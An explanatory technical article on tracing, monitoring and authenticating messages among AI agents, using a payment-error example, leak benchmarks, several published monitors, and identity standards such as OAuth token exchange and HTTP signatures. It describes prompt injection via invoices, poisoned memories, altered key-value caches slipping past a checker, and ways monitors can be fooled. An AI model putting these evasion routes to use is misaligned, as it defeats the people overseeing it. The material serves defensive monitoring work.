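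Readable copies from both sides would show whether S received 22 and sent 71, without relying on S's own log. If S uses a remote model, a kernel tap on S's machine can also capture what S's software sent to the model and what came back. The table shows the account number for invoice 114 at each of these four points.

| S received | S's software sent to the model | The model returned | S sent to B | Where the number changed |
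|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 | Before S |
| 22 | 71 | 71 | 71 | In S's software, perhaps because it added an old supplier record |
| 22 | 22 | 71 | 71 | In the model's answer |
| 22 | 22 | 22 | 71 | On S's machine, after the model answered |
| 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | After S |

The fix depends on the cause. If the model swapped two numbers, the company could have S's software copy account numbers directly instead of asking the model to repeat them. If the software added an old record, a better model wouldn't help.

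### When the tap and the log disagree

Suppose the gateway logged that it forwarded 22, but a tap just before S recorded 71. Either the text changed between those two points or one of the records is wrong. An investigator with only the gateway's log would not have suspected either problem.

If a message appears only in the tap's record, it may have bypassed the gateway, or somebody may have deleted its log entry. If it appears only in the log, the tap may have dropped it, or somebody may have invented the entry. The pattern of missing records helps distinguish accidents from tampering. If a tap loses 0.3% of messages at random, the chance that it loses two particular messages is about nine in a million. So if the only two missing records are both payments to the account ending in 71, random loss is an unlikely explanation. The investigator should still check how busy the network was, because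 an overloaded tap tends to lose many messages at once.

A tap makes a record more independent when it is produced, but someone can still edit the file afterwards, so the tap's record isn't necessarily the right one. Wang and colleagues treat how a record was produced and how it is protected against later changes as separate properties, and found that few systems report protection that would reveal tampering.

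### Messages that taps can't read

Two agents can run in the same process and pass text to each other in memory, so nothing crosses the network and the kernel has no file or connection to record. The runtime can publish an event if its developers included one. Otherwise, the text may become visible only when the receiving agent includes it in a prompt to a remote model, which a kernel tap can capture before encryption. If the model also runs in the same process, the tap can't capture the text this way.

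In some experimental systems, agents pass each other key-value caches instead of text. A key-value cache holds the intermediate results that a language model stores for every token (a word or part of a word) as it reads. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that one agent can continue from another's cache if both use the same model architecture. This preserves information that a written summary would lose. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) found that agents that shared caches scored higher on their tests than agents that exchanged text.

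A tap can copy a cache, but an investigator can't read it like a message. The caches in Brito and Baquero's main experiment came to about 279 megabytes per question, roughly 70,000 times the size of a 4-kilobyte message, so a network tap could easily show that something unusual had passed between two machines. The agents also sent a short written statement with each cache, but in the experiment, a checker that read only the statements missed caches that an attacker had altered.

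Brito and Baquero had more success with a record that identifies the sender and contains a hash of the cache, protected by a secret key. The receiver can use the record to detect whether anyone replaced the cache in transit. The record can also help establish which agent sent the cache, but not what information the cache contained or whether that information was true.

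## Examining the messages for errors, leaks and misconduct

Once a gateway, queue or tap has captured the messages, software has to put them in order and group them by task. This takes work even when the messages share a format, because records with the same structure can differ in meaning, as Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of agent logs. For example, one agent may log "completed" when the bank confirms a payment, and another when it sends the order. A monitor that treats the two alike will miss failed payments.

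The monitor then looks for errors, such as a changed account number; leaks, where an agent passes on data the recipient doesn't need; and misconduct, such as obeying an attacker's instructions.

### What a check of final outputs misses

Many companies check only what their agents finally deliver to a user. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how many leaks this misses. Its 1,000 tasks covered healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each came with a store of sensitive data, typically 29 fields, of which the agents needed about three. Any other field that appeared in an output, a message or the shared memory counted as a leak. Each of five language models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

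The single agents leaked data in 43.2% of their final outputs and the two-agent teams in 27.2%, so a company that checked only outputs would conclude that the teams were safer. But the teams leaked data in their messages to each other in 68.8% of runs, and in shared memory in 46.7%. Overall, 68.9% of the teams' runs contained a leak in the output, messages or shared memory.

In 2,076 of the team runs, the messages or memory contained a leak but the final output did not. These make up 41.7% of all runs, including those without any leak, though El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the figure as the share of violations that output checks miss. Leaks occurred in 68.9% of runs, so checking only the final output misses about 60% of the runs that leaked (41.7 ÷ 68.9). A perfect monitor on the messages alone would have caught almost all of them.

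These rates depend on a strict definition of a leak, which counts an agent sending a fellow agent a full medical record even if no outsider reads it. The models also date from 2024 and differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 28.1% of its runs' messages and Mistral Large in 96.2%, so current models could be far from the average. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because their detector misses some leaks, but it also flags some clean passages, which raises the figures. An expert who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks confirmed 94.

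### Fixed rules

A rule-based monitor compares a message's text or fields with a pattern, a list or a limit. It reports whether there was a match and which rule applied, so a reviewer can see at once why it raised an alert.

In the payment example, a rule could hold any payment order whose account differs from the one in the supplier register. This would stop the payment to the account ending 71, whichever agent introduced the number. It would also stop a correct payment to a supplier that had just changed banks, and it wouldn't help if the register was wrong.

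Rules can cover where messages go as well as what they contain. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes software that uses the system's design to map every permitted path between agents and tools before the agents start work. If agent S, which only summarises invoices, called the payment service directly, a monitor with this map could flag the call without reading its contents.

Rules work badly when an agent rephrases information. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested several methods on 1,000 passages from their agents' runs. Searching for marker strings planted in the data found only 8% of the leaks, with no false alarms. Adding patterns for things like card numbers and diagnosis codes raised this to 18%, with false alarms on 0.2% of clean passages. Most of the remaining leaks were paraphrases, such as a statement that a patient was being treated for diabetes in place of the diagnosis code. Some false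 alarms came from harmless numbers, such as a ticket number that resembled a US social security number.

### A language model that reads in context

A language model can recognise a paraphrase. A small model that El Yagoubi and colleagues used as a judge found 92.6% of the leaks in the same passages, but it also raised more false alarms. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean passages according to one of their tables and 4.8% according to their text.

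The model needs to know what each agent is supposed to do, because a message with a salary in it may be normal for a payroll agent and alarming for a travel agent. Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *MAStitch*, describe a monitor that gets this context from the system's own configuration. Its input is the log of a whole task, together with each agent's role, tools and expected output. It works as follows:

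1. Software splits the log into pieces, one for each run of an agent.
2. A language model reads each piece against that agent's configuration. It returns a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more suspicious, with a list of problems, an explanation and a short summary.
3. A second model goes through these results in order and estimates how likely it is that something has compromised the system.
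4. The monitor raises an alert if any single score or the overall estimate crosses a threshold.

Vaknin and colleagues tested MAStitch on six kinds of threat, including hidden instructions on web pages, poisoned databases and insecure code. Each test set had 200 logs, half of them harmful. On average, the monitor detected 88.2% of harmful logs and raised false alarms on 7.8% of clean ones. The false-alarm rate was 31% for insecure code and about 3% across the other five threats. A single model with a carefully written prompt was more accurate than MAStitch on misinformation attacks (91% against 85%), but it did much worse on several of the other threats.

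Knowing the configuration helped. Without it, the detection rate fell to 78.3% and the false-alarm rate rose to 10%.

It's unclear whether MAStitch would catch the wrong account number. The first model would receive S's inputs and summary and could compare them, but Vaknin and colleagues excluded hallucinations from their tests, and an account number that S made up or mixed up is closer to a hallucination than to an attack. The second model receives only the first model's results. If these leave out the account number, it can't detect the change, so the monitor has the same weakness as the summarising agent it is checking. *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (2025) addresses ordinary errors more directly. Its detector, which doesn't need examples that people have labelled as errors, judges each step against the earlier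 ones and prompts the agent to correct any that look wrong.

An attacker who can write instructions to an agent can also write them to the model that monitors it. Long logs are also a problem because MAStitch has to cut whatever exceeds the model's limit. Agents may also use words in ways an outside reader doesn't understand, so a message that passes every check may still be harmful.

### Anomalies in who writes to whom

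The third kind of monitor treats the agents as a graph. Each agent is a point, and a line runs from one agent to another if the first sends its output to the second. The monitor learns what normal exchanges look like and flags agents or messages that differ from them, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such a detector, called XG-Guard. It first converts each agent's response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A neural network then combines this vector with those of the agents that send it messages, giving a new vector *h* for each agent. The average over all *N* agents represents the theme of the conversation, and an agent's anomaly score is its distance from that theme:

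theme = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) ÷ N

score of agent i = distance(hᵢ, theme)

XG-Guard does this for whole responses and for individual tokens, then combines the two scores. The token scores help explain an alert. In one example, they highlighted the phrase "should be accepted as accurate". They sometimes highlight punctuation as well.

Pan and colleagues tested the detector on six data sets and four ways of connecting the agents. They report that the chance of a randomly chosen attacker scoring higher than a randomly chosen honest agent ranged from 87% to nearly 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Isolating the flagged agents worked better against some attacks than others. With one kind of memory attack on agents in a chain, it cut the share of agents misbehaving after three rounds from 21% to 3%, but with one kind of prompt attack on randomly connected agents, the share fell only from 38%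 to 25%.

The tests were also much easier than real monitoring. XG-Guard always flags the three agents with the highest scores. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which follows the same setup, describes it as eight agents with three attacks. If all eight agents were honest, XG-Guard would still flag three of them.

SAIGuard, Shi and colleagues' own detector, sets a threshold instead, and it checks each message before delivery. It adds the message to the recipient's point in the graph and uses a neural network to estimate how the effects would spread over several rounds. A second network, which has learned only from clean runs, tries to reconstruct the result. A poor reconstruction means that the message would put the agents in an unfamiliar state. The threshold comes from the reconstruction errors in clean runs:

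threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median distance of those errors from their median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. On a data set of poisoned memories, 98.4% of SAIGuard's alerts were correct, and it found 99.0% of the harmful messages. Averaged over four kinds of attack, it cut the attackers' success rate from 34.6% to 5.4%, compared with 16.5% for XG-Guard.

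Neither detector is well suited to catching the payment error. Two summaries that differ only in whether an account ends in 22 or 71 would have almost identical vectors, so the wrong number would probably look normal. Graph detectors are better suited to catching an agent that starts pursuing a different goal.

### Nine true alerts among a thousand false ones

In most published tests, a large share of the messages or agents are harmful. In a working company, very few are. Suppose the agents exchange 100,000 messages a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

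true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are true = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

At two minutes per alert, reviewers would spend about 34 hours a day to find nine harmful messages. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because even perfect detection would add only one true alert. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 harmless messages.

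A false-alarm rate of 1% is not pessimistic. SAIGuard's threshold would flag about 0.13% of clean scores if they followed a bell curve, but with eight agents it checks nine scores for every message, one per agent and one for the whole system. That allows false alarms on up to 1.2% of clean messages. The methods that El Yagoubi and colleagues tested would give the following results if their rates carried over to this company's messages:

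| Method | Harmful messages found | False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | 8% | 0% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Markers and patterns | 18% | 0.2% | 1.8 | 200 |
| Language model as judge | 92.6% | 6.2% | 9.3 | 6,200 |
| Monitor in the example above | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 |

Published tests are also too small to establish very low false-alarm rates. MAStitch raised no false alarms in one test, but that test had only 100 clean logs. A monitor that wrongly flags 3% of clean logs would have about a 1 in 20 chance of raising no false alarms in a test that size.

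One remedy is to check the first monitor's alerts with a second monitor. If the second keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones, the 1,009 alerts fall to about 58, of which eight are true. The gain will be smaller if both monitors tend to make the same mistakes. Using the expensive monitor only for the second check also saves money. MAStitch needs about 60,000 tokens per log, so if the 100,000 messages belonged to 10,000 tasks, running it on every task's log would take 600 million tokens a day.

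### Grouping alerts by task or sender

If each of those 10,000 tasks has ten messages and the false alarms fall at random, they affect about 956 tasks, so showing reviewers one alert per task instead of one per message saves little work. Requiring at least two alerts in a task saves much more, since only about 43 clean tasks a day would reach that number by chance.

The two-alert requirement catches harmful messages more reliably when they are concentrated in a few tasks. If ten harmful messages are split evenly between two tasks, the monitor will almost certainly flag both. If each is in a separate task, the monitor will flag fewer than one of the ten tasks on average. A message with a wrong account number may well be the only harmful one in its task, so a single alert from a precise rule, such as the comparison with the supplier register, should be enough to flag the task. The two-alert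 requirement is better for weaker signals.

In practice, more than 43 clean tasks would pass the requirement, because false alarms aren't independent. If S copies an odd but harmless phrase from an invoice and B repeats it, one phrase can cause three alerts.

Reading a task's messages together can also reveal problems that don't show in any single message. *SentinelAgent* gives the example of messages that each look valid but together grant an agent permissions it shouldn't have. *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that leaks can arise across several steps and agents.

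Grouping alerts by sender helps find an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. If 100 agents each send 1,000 messages a day, a typical agent causes about ten false alarms. An agent that sent all ten harmful messages would have about 19 alerts. On most days, at most one other agent would reach that number. This works only if the log identifies each agent. If a gateway replaces their names with its own, all 100 look like one sender with about 1,000 alerts.

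The agent with the most alerts may itself be a victim. *GUARDIAN* (2025) and *PropGuard* (2026) both give each agent a separate point in the graph for every round, so an investigator can follow a problem as it spreads. In a worked example from *PropGuard*, three attackers had risk scores of about 1 from the start. The five honest agents began at 0, but the attackers' messages influenced them, and by the third round their scores had risen to between 0.62 and 0.93. Someone who looked only at that round might have shut down all eight agents. The order in which the scores rose better indicates where the problem began.

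### Before or after a rewriter

Agent S rewrites what it receives, so a monitor placed before S examines different text from one placed after it. A monitor before S can read A's original wording, "account ending 22", and any suspicious phrasing that S might reword. For example, if an invoice contained the instruction "ignore the approval limit", S might summarise it as "approval limit does not apply", which looks much more like ordinary business. A monitor before S can also detect sensitive data that leaks to S but doesn't appear in the final output because S leaves it out of its summary.

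The monitor after S examines the text that B will act on, including anything S added or got wrong. It also avoids some unnecessary alerts, because S may drop a harmful instruction altogether. (An operator might still want to know that someone had sent it.)

Neither monitor can catch the payment error by itself, because the one before S receives a correct account number and the one after S receives a plausible one. A supplier register would help, but without one, the company has to compare the summary with the input. The rule has to compare the number, amount and account for each invoice separately. If it only checked that every account number in the summary also appears in the input, it would miss the error if S swapped the accounts of invoices 114 and 115.

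The monitor's response to a mismatch should depend on where the change happened. If someone has altered a message in transit between two honest agents, Shi and colleagues' method deletes the message and asks the sender to produce it again, without cutting the sender off. This makes sense if someone at the gateway changed A's message. If S introduced the error, a new summary from S might fix it or repeat it, so the monitor should repeat the comparison before B receives the new text.

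### Reading live or later

A live monitor in the messages' path can stop the payment before B makes it, but it has to decide quickly and without knowing what happens next. MAStitch took about 13 seconds per log in Vaknin and colleagues' tests. LumiMAS, a small trained detector used for comparison, took about 0.1 seconds. But it was right only half the time on poisoned databases, no better than guessing on a balanced test.

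False alarms in live monitoring also delay harmless messages, about 1,000 a day for the monitor in the example. Removing data automatically instead of holding messages can prevent agents from completing tasks. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter meant to mask sensitive fields the agents didn't need in messages and memory, and tested it on 120 tasks. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed data the filter had removed.

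A monitor that reads messages after a task ends can use the whole task, including its outcome. It can take into account a supplier's confirmation of new bank details, or search old messages for a kind of attack that nobody knew about when the agents sent them. However, it reads the messages too late to stop B from paying.

A company can combine live monitoring with later review by holding back only the messages that lead to actions it can't easily reverse. If 500 of its 100,000 daily messages are payment orders, a live monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would delay about five legitimate payments a day, few enough for a person to check each one. A slower monitor can read the other 99,500 afterwards.

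## When a gateway or shared account replaces the sender's identity

In the payment example, the gateway forwards A's text unchanged but under its own credential, so agent S can't tell which agent behind the gateway wrote it.

### Many machines behind one address

Internet providers created the same problem when they began to put many customers behind one public address. They had little choice after the pool of unassigned addresses in the older format, IPv4, ran out in February 2011. An address translator replaces each customer's address with the shared one and uses the connection's port number to send replies to the right customer.

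Before providers shared addresses, an investigator could give a provider a public address and learn which customer had used it. When many customers share an address, the address alone no longer identifies the customer. *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011) therefore recommends that servers also log the source port and the time. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, published it as RFC 6302. The time should be accurate to the second or better, because some address translators reassign a port to another customer almost immediately. It should also be in UTC, because the local time zone can get lost when a report passes between offices.

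Suppose a server logs an attack from port 47011 at 14:03:07. The translator's log shows that customer 12 had that port until 14:03:05 and customer 31 had it from 14:03:06. If the server's clock is two seconds fast, the investigator will blame customer 31 for an attack that came from customer 12.

The investigator needs both the server's log, to learn which port to look up, and the translator's log, to trace that port to someone. But according to a later IETF draft, *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, servers don't routinely record the port, which makes it harder for police to identify suspects.

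### From ports to request identifiers

A gateway that swaps credentials hides which agent sent a request, just as a network address translator hides which machine sent it. Suppose the gateway forwards 200 requests a second under one credential, and its clock and S's may differ by up to a quarter of a second either way. An investigator who has only the time in S's log must consider every request in a half-second window, or about 100 candidates (200 × 0.5).

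Better clocks help, but even if they agreed to within a millisecond, about a third of requests would still have at least one other request in the window. The text of a request may show which agent sent it if it mentions a specific invoice, such as invoice 114, but many agents send identical requests such as "list today's invoices".

A request identifier reduces the 100 candidates to one, however inaccurate the clocks are. The gateway creates a random value for each request, logs it beside A's credential and includes it in the request to S, which logs it too. The value identifies the request as the port number did, but the gateway never reuses it. A trace identifier is not specific enough, because all the requests in a task share it. The gateway's span identifier, such as g1 in the earlier example, would work if both the gateway and S log it.

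### Accounts that several agents share

A gateway can at least record who called it. If 20 agents instead call a service directly with the same API key (a secret string that a program sends with each request), the service logs one account for all 20, and no component holds a table that links each request to an agent. An investigator then has to rely on the agents' own logs, a kernel tap or network addresses.

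The real number of candidates may be higher than 20. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that a static key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. People often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. (A shared credential, for the software repository Artifactory, comes up again in the later section on the July 2026 incident.)

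Employees also share their passwords with agents, or run agents on a laptop under their own user account. If an agent then makes a payment, the log shows that the employee made it. NIST objects that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to hold someone to an action that they later deny. An employee who made a fraudulent payment could blame the agent, and an employee whose agent made one might be unable to prove it.

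### Forwarding headers

The gateway can also name the original caller in the request itself. Web proxies do this with a header that Petersson and Nilsson (2014), in *Forwarded HTTP Extension*, define. Each proxy adds the address of the party that connected to it. In their example, a client at 192.0.2.43 calls a proxy at 198.51.100.17, which calls another proxy at 203.0.113.60, which calls the server. Leaving out some extra fields, the server receives:

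`Forwarded: for=192.0.2.43, for=198.51.100.17`

The last proxy isn't in the list, but the server can get its address from the connection. An address may not single out an agent, so the gateway in the payment example could use a label instead. The standard allows labels that begin with an underscore, such as `for=_agent-A`.

Any party on the way, including the client, can write or change this header. An intruder who can reach S directly could send it a payment request marked `for=_agent-A`. S can keep a list of trusted proxies, but Petersson and Nilsson point out that this doesn't validate entries from before the request reached a trusted proxy. If the server in their example trusts only the last proxy, it can rely on 198.51.100.17, because the proxy received a connection directly from that address. It can't rely on 192.0.2.43, which the first proxy could have forged. An attacker on the network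 can also alter the header unless the connections are secure.

S should therefore accept the header only from a gateway that has proved its identity. The gateway should delete any such header an agent sends and write a new one based on the credential it checked. S then relies on the gateway to identify A as the caller, which is enough to investigate an honest mistake. But an attacker who controls the gateway can name any agent in the header.

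Forwarding headers are also meant only for requests. Petersson and Nilsson say that servers and proxies should never copy the header into a response, because it can reveal the whole chain of proxies to the client. So if a remote agent answers through a gateway, the caller needs another way to learn who produced the answer. Petersson and Nilsson also advise against keeping the header on an outgoing request that isn't a direct consequence of the incoming one. S's summary results from 40 incoming messages, so copying the header from one of them would be misleading.

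### Delegation chains in tokens

A token is harder to alter than a header because it is usually signed, and editing a signed token invalidates the signature. It is a short record in which an authorization server names a party and states what that party may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) describes how an intermediary can exchange one token for another as a request moves along. The standard extends OAuth, a common framework for giving programs limited access to services.

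The new token can express either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the gateway receives a token that names only the party it is acting for, so S can't tell that the gateway took part. With delegation, the token names both. Companies that want to trace messages need delegation, which would work like this in the payment example:

1. A sends the gateway its message and a token. The token shows that A is acting for the accounts department.
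2. The gateway sends A's token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`, and a token of its own as the `actor_token`. If it leaves out its own, the server can't express delegation.
3. The server checks both tokens and issues a new one for use with S.
4. The gateway forwards A's text with the new token. S checks the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time.

The new token could contain the following:

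```
{
  "iss": "company-token-server",
  "aud": "agent-S",
  "exp": 1791388860,
  "sub": "accounts-department",
  "act": {
    "sub": "gateway",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
  }
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` the intended recipient, `exp` the expiry time in seconds since 1970, and `sub` the party on whose behalf the request is made. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the nested `act` identifies the previous one. The accounts department delegated to A, which delegated to the gateway. If two companies each have an "agent-A", the entry also needs the issuer's name to distinguish them.

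S may log the inner entry but must not base access decisions on it. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and allow a receiver to consider only the current actor and the top-level fields in those decisions. S therefore can't use this token to enforce a rule that it accepts invoices only from A. The inner entry may also be missing, because the authorization server decides whether to include several parties, and the standard advises against including unnecessary personal data in a token.

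More fundamentally, the token doesn't cover the text of the message, so someone who controls the gateway could change 22 to 71 and attach the genuine token to the altered message. The chain shows how authority passed from one party to the next, not who wrote the account number. It is also a single line of actors, so it has the same problem with S's 40 inputs as a trace does.

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up from February 2026, explains how an attacker may also be able to obtain a signed token for a delegation chain that never happened. Suppose the attacker controls the gateway and has a credential belonging to agent N, which works for another department. The attacker submits the token from A's task together with N's credential. Both are valid, and the standard doesn't require the authorization server to check that they belong to the same task.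 The server issues a token in which N is the current actor, so a payment the attacker ordered looks as if N made it.

The write-up reports no test on a real server, and its unnamed author used two AI models to develop and check the argument. Still, the attack follows from what the standard leaves out. The argument is strongest when the attacker has stolen N's credential. If N handed it over willingly, N arguably took part, though without permission.

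A company can make splicing harder with the standard's `may_act` field, which names the parties allowed to act next. If the field in A's token names only the gateway, the authorization server can reject N. The write-up also recommends keeping a separate record of every delegation and comparing tokens with it. That record would help in ordinary investigations too, because a token exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old and new tokens.

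### A signature from the origin

A has to sign the text to protect it. A holds a private key, and S holds the matching public key, which can check A's signatures but can't create them. RFC 9421 by Backman, Richer and Sporny, the standard for signing web messages, lets the sender choose which parts of a message to sign, because intermediaries may change some parts on the way.

The standard has no direct way to sign the body of a message. Instead, A computes a hash of "invoice 114, EUR 4,800, account ending 22", puts the hash in a header and signs the header. With the long values shortened, A's request would include:

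```
Content-Digest: sha-512=:k3Vt...:
Signature-Input: agent-a=("@method" "content-digest");created=1791388800;keyid="key-A"
Signature: agent-a=:9fQz...:
```

S reads the list of signed parts and checks that it includes everything S requires. S then looks up the key and decides whether to trust it. Under the IETF standard, verification must fail if S doesn't know or trust the key. Otherwise, S rebuilds the signed data from the message it received and verifies the signature. S then hashes the body and compares the result with the hash in the header. If S's software skips this comparison, someone could replace the whole body and the signature would still pass.

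If anyone at the gateway changes 22 to 71, the hashes won't match. The attacker might then remove A's signature, so S must reject unsigned messages. The gateway can add its own signature beside A's, because the standard allows several on one message. S then has evidence of both the origin and the last hop.

A gateway often changes the web address when it forwards a request, so if agent A signs the address, honest forwarding will break the signature. If A doesn't sign it, a compromised gateway can deliver the message to the wrong agent. Agent A can avoid both problems by naming the intended recipient in the body and signing the body but not the address.

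A compromised gateway could also send a genuine payment request twice. To prevent this, S can reject messages with an old creation time and require each message to contain a value that A never reuses. The standard gives both only as examples of rules an application may add, so developers have to implement them.

The standard also lets the signer and the verifier share one secret. S could then have produced A's signature itself, so the signature can't settle a dispute between A and S. If the gateway also has the secret, perhaps because it checks messages before forwarding them, it can forge A's signature too.

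Even a valid signature shows only that someone with A's key signed the text. If a hidden instruction in an invoice led A to write the wrong account number, A's signature would still be valid. The signature also can't be reused for S's summary, because any edit to the text invalidates it, as the next section explains.

### An identity for each running agent

A token or signature can identify the sending agent only if that agent has its own credential. If a company runs 50 copies of its invoice reader under one name, a valid signature from "invoice-reader" could have come from any of the 50. The copies may behave differently even if they run the same program, for example if one has read a malicious invoice and kept the invoice's instructions in memory.

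NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credential, tied to the user or system that operates it. The platform that runs the agent usually supplies this credential. In comments to NIST, Spruce Systems (2026), a digital identity company, proposed that the platform give the agent's running environment a credential along with its storage and network access, and that the identity be tied to particular hardware, software and an organisation.

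In the payment example, the platform would start a copy of the invoice reader, name it `invoice-reader/17` and give it a credential that expires when the copy stops. SPIFFE, a protocol that NIST mentions, supports such identities. The platform should also record the copy's model version, configuration and owner, and keep that record after the copy stops. Without that record, an investigator who finds `invoice-reader/17` in a log is in much the same position as one who has a port number but not the translator's log.

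NIST also recommends making tokens harder to reuse. Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary token can present it, including a gateway that received it from A. A method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) requires the sender to prove that it also holds a particular key, so a stolen token is much less useful.

A separate identity for each agent doesn't stop the gateway from replacing it. It only makes the other methods more precise:

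| Method | Who has to take part | What it establishes if the gateway is honest | What someone who controls the gateway can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request identifier in both logs | Gateway, S | Which entry in the gateway's log matches the request | Enter another agent's name in the log |
| Forwarding header | Gateway, S | Whose credential the gateway accepted | Name any agent |
| Token with nested actors | A, gateway, S, authorization server | How authority passed from A to the gateway | Attach the token to different text; add an actor whose credential it holds |
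| Origin's signature | A, S; the gateway must leave the signed parts intact | That someone with A's key signed this exact text | Block or delay the message; repeat or redirect it if S lacks the extra checks |
| Identity for each running agent | Agent platform, gateway | Which copy of the program called the gateway | Send its own identity instead |

For most messages inside one company, a request identifier and a forwarding header are a good start. They require changes only at the gateway and the receiver, and they are enough to trace an unintentional error. For payments, I would not rely on the gateway. A's signature is worth the extra work there because it is the only method in the table that protects the account number.

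### Agent identity standards in late 2026

Token exchange and message signatures are established standards, but nobody has yet standardised how to use them along a chain of agents. The IETF has several proposals, all of them drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after about six months unless someone renews it.

Token exchange has no standard way to preserve and check a chain of actors over several exchanges, according to the IETF's *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), an April draft that mentions both MCP and A2A. The draft proposes six sets of rules and specifies when a receiver may treat the nested actors as authoritative. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) also define six sets in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a June draft that expires on 17 December 2026. Some of these sets disclose the full chain, while others disclose a subset or only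 the current actor.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a different gap. Existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token, or to indicate the actor's type. An investigator reading two companies' logs would need both. The draft expires on 1 November 2026.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, about a possible demonstration of existing standards applied to agents. The NCCoE invited comments until 2 April, including on auditing and non-repudiation. The aim is a practical guide for enterprises based on commercially available technology, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026).

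*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session on 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration as planned. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence), gives the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The NCCoE has released a summary of the responses but has not yet drafted a project description.

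Reliable ways to identify agents that act for consumers will probably take longer to develop. NIST notes that a company has little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer if the two share a password. Work on credentials that tie an agent to its user is still at an early stage.

### Accountability and tracking

An identity that lasts long enough to trace a bad payment also lets every receiver link an agent's requests to each other. If A always uses the same name, a supplier could count A's queries and estimate how much business A's company does. If an agent works for one person, a record of its requests largely shows what that person did.

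Internet engineers have had this argument before. *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (2014), a message to an IETF mailing list, reported concerns about RFC 6302 after revelations about government surveillance. Detailed logs that help police find an attacker can also help a government track other users.

Petersson and Nilsson propose that forwarding headers use random identifiers by default, with a new one for each request. A supplier that receives `for=_x81k` and later `for=_p30d` can't tell from these labels whether one agent sent both requests. The gateway's operator can still trace each request to A if the gateway logged the labels.

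When a gateway replaces the sender's identity, the supplier can no longer group alerts by sender, so an agent that misbehaves 19 times looks like 19 agents that each misbehaved once. The supplier has to report the requests to the gateway's operator, who may be slow to respond or have reasons not to.

Forwarding A's signature to the supplier would undo the privacy benefit, because the signature includes an identifier for A's key that stays the same from message to message. The gateway could instead verify the signature, keep the signed original and forward the message with only a random identifier. In a dispute, the gateway's operator would have to produce a message with A's valid signature, so it couldn't blame A for text that A never signed, though it could still claim to have lost the original.

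The case for lasting identities is stronger inside a company, because the company's investigators need to track an agent over time. But if each agent's identity is tied to an employee, managers can use the same records to track the employee. The company can reduce this risk by storing the table that links agents to employees separately from the message logs and opening it only for a specific investigation.

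## When an agent or tool rewrites the text

Agent A can sign its message about invoice 114, and the signature will protect the account number until the message reaches agent S. But S's job is to replace A's words with a summary. A signature covers a hash of the exact text, and any edit changes the hash. If S shortens "account" to "acct", the check fails just as it would if S had changed 22 to 71. Agent B can tell that this isn't the text A signed, but not what changed or whether the change matters.

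S can sign the summary with its own key. A valid signature then shows that someone with S's key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show where the 71 came from, and it would be valid even if S's model had made the number up.

For a payment, S could also attach A's signed original. B's software can then verify A's signature, compare the account number in the original with the one in the summary, and stop the payment if they differ. Forty originals of 4 kilobytes each come to only 160 kilobytes, and B's model doesn't have to read them. This won't work if S's job is to remove confidential data. B's software also still has to match each line of the summary to its original.

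### Email signatures and mailing lists

Email engineers faced the same problem with mailing lists. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets a domain sign the messages it sends, and a list that adds a footer or edits the subject line can break the signature. Services that scan mail for threats replace links and remove malicious content, which "almost always" breaks signatures too, according to *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long and colleagues, 2019). A second check, SPF, compares the sending server's address with a list that the sender's domain publishes. It usually fails after forwarding, because the forwarder's server isn't on the list. A legitimate message can therefore fail both checks, and the receiver may reject it.

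With ARC, each handler records what it found before it changed anything:

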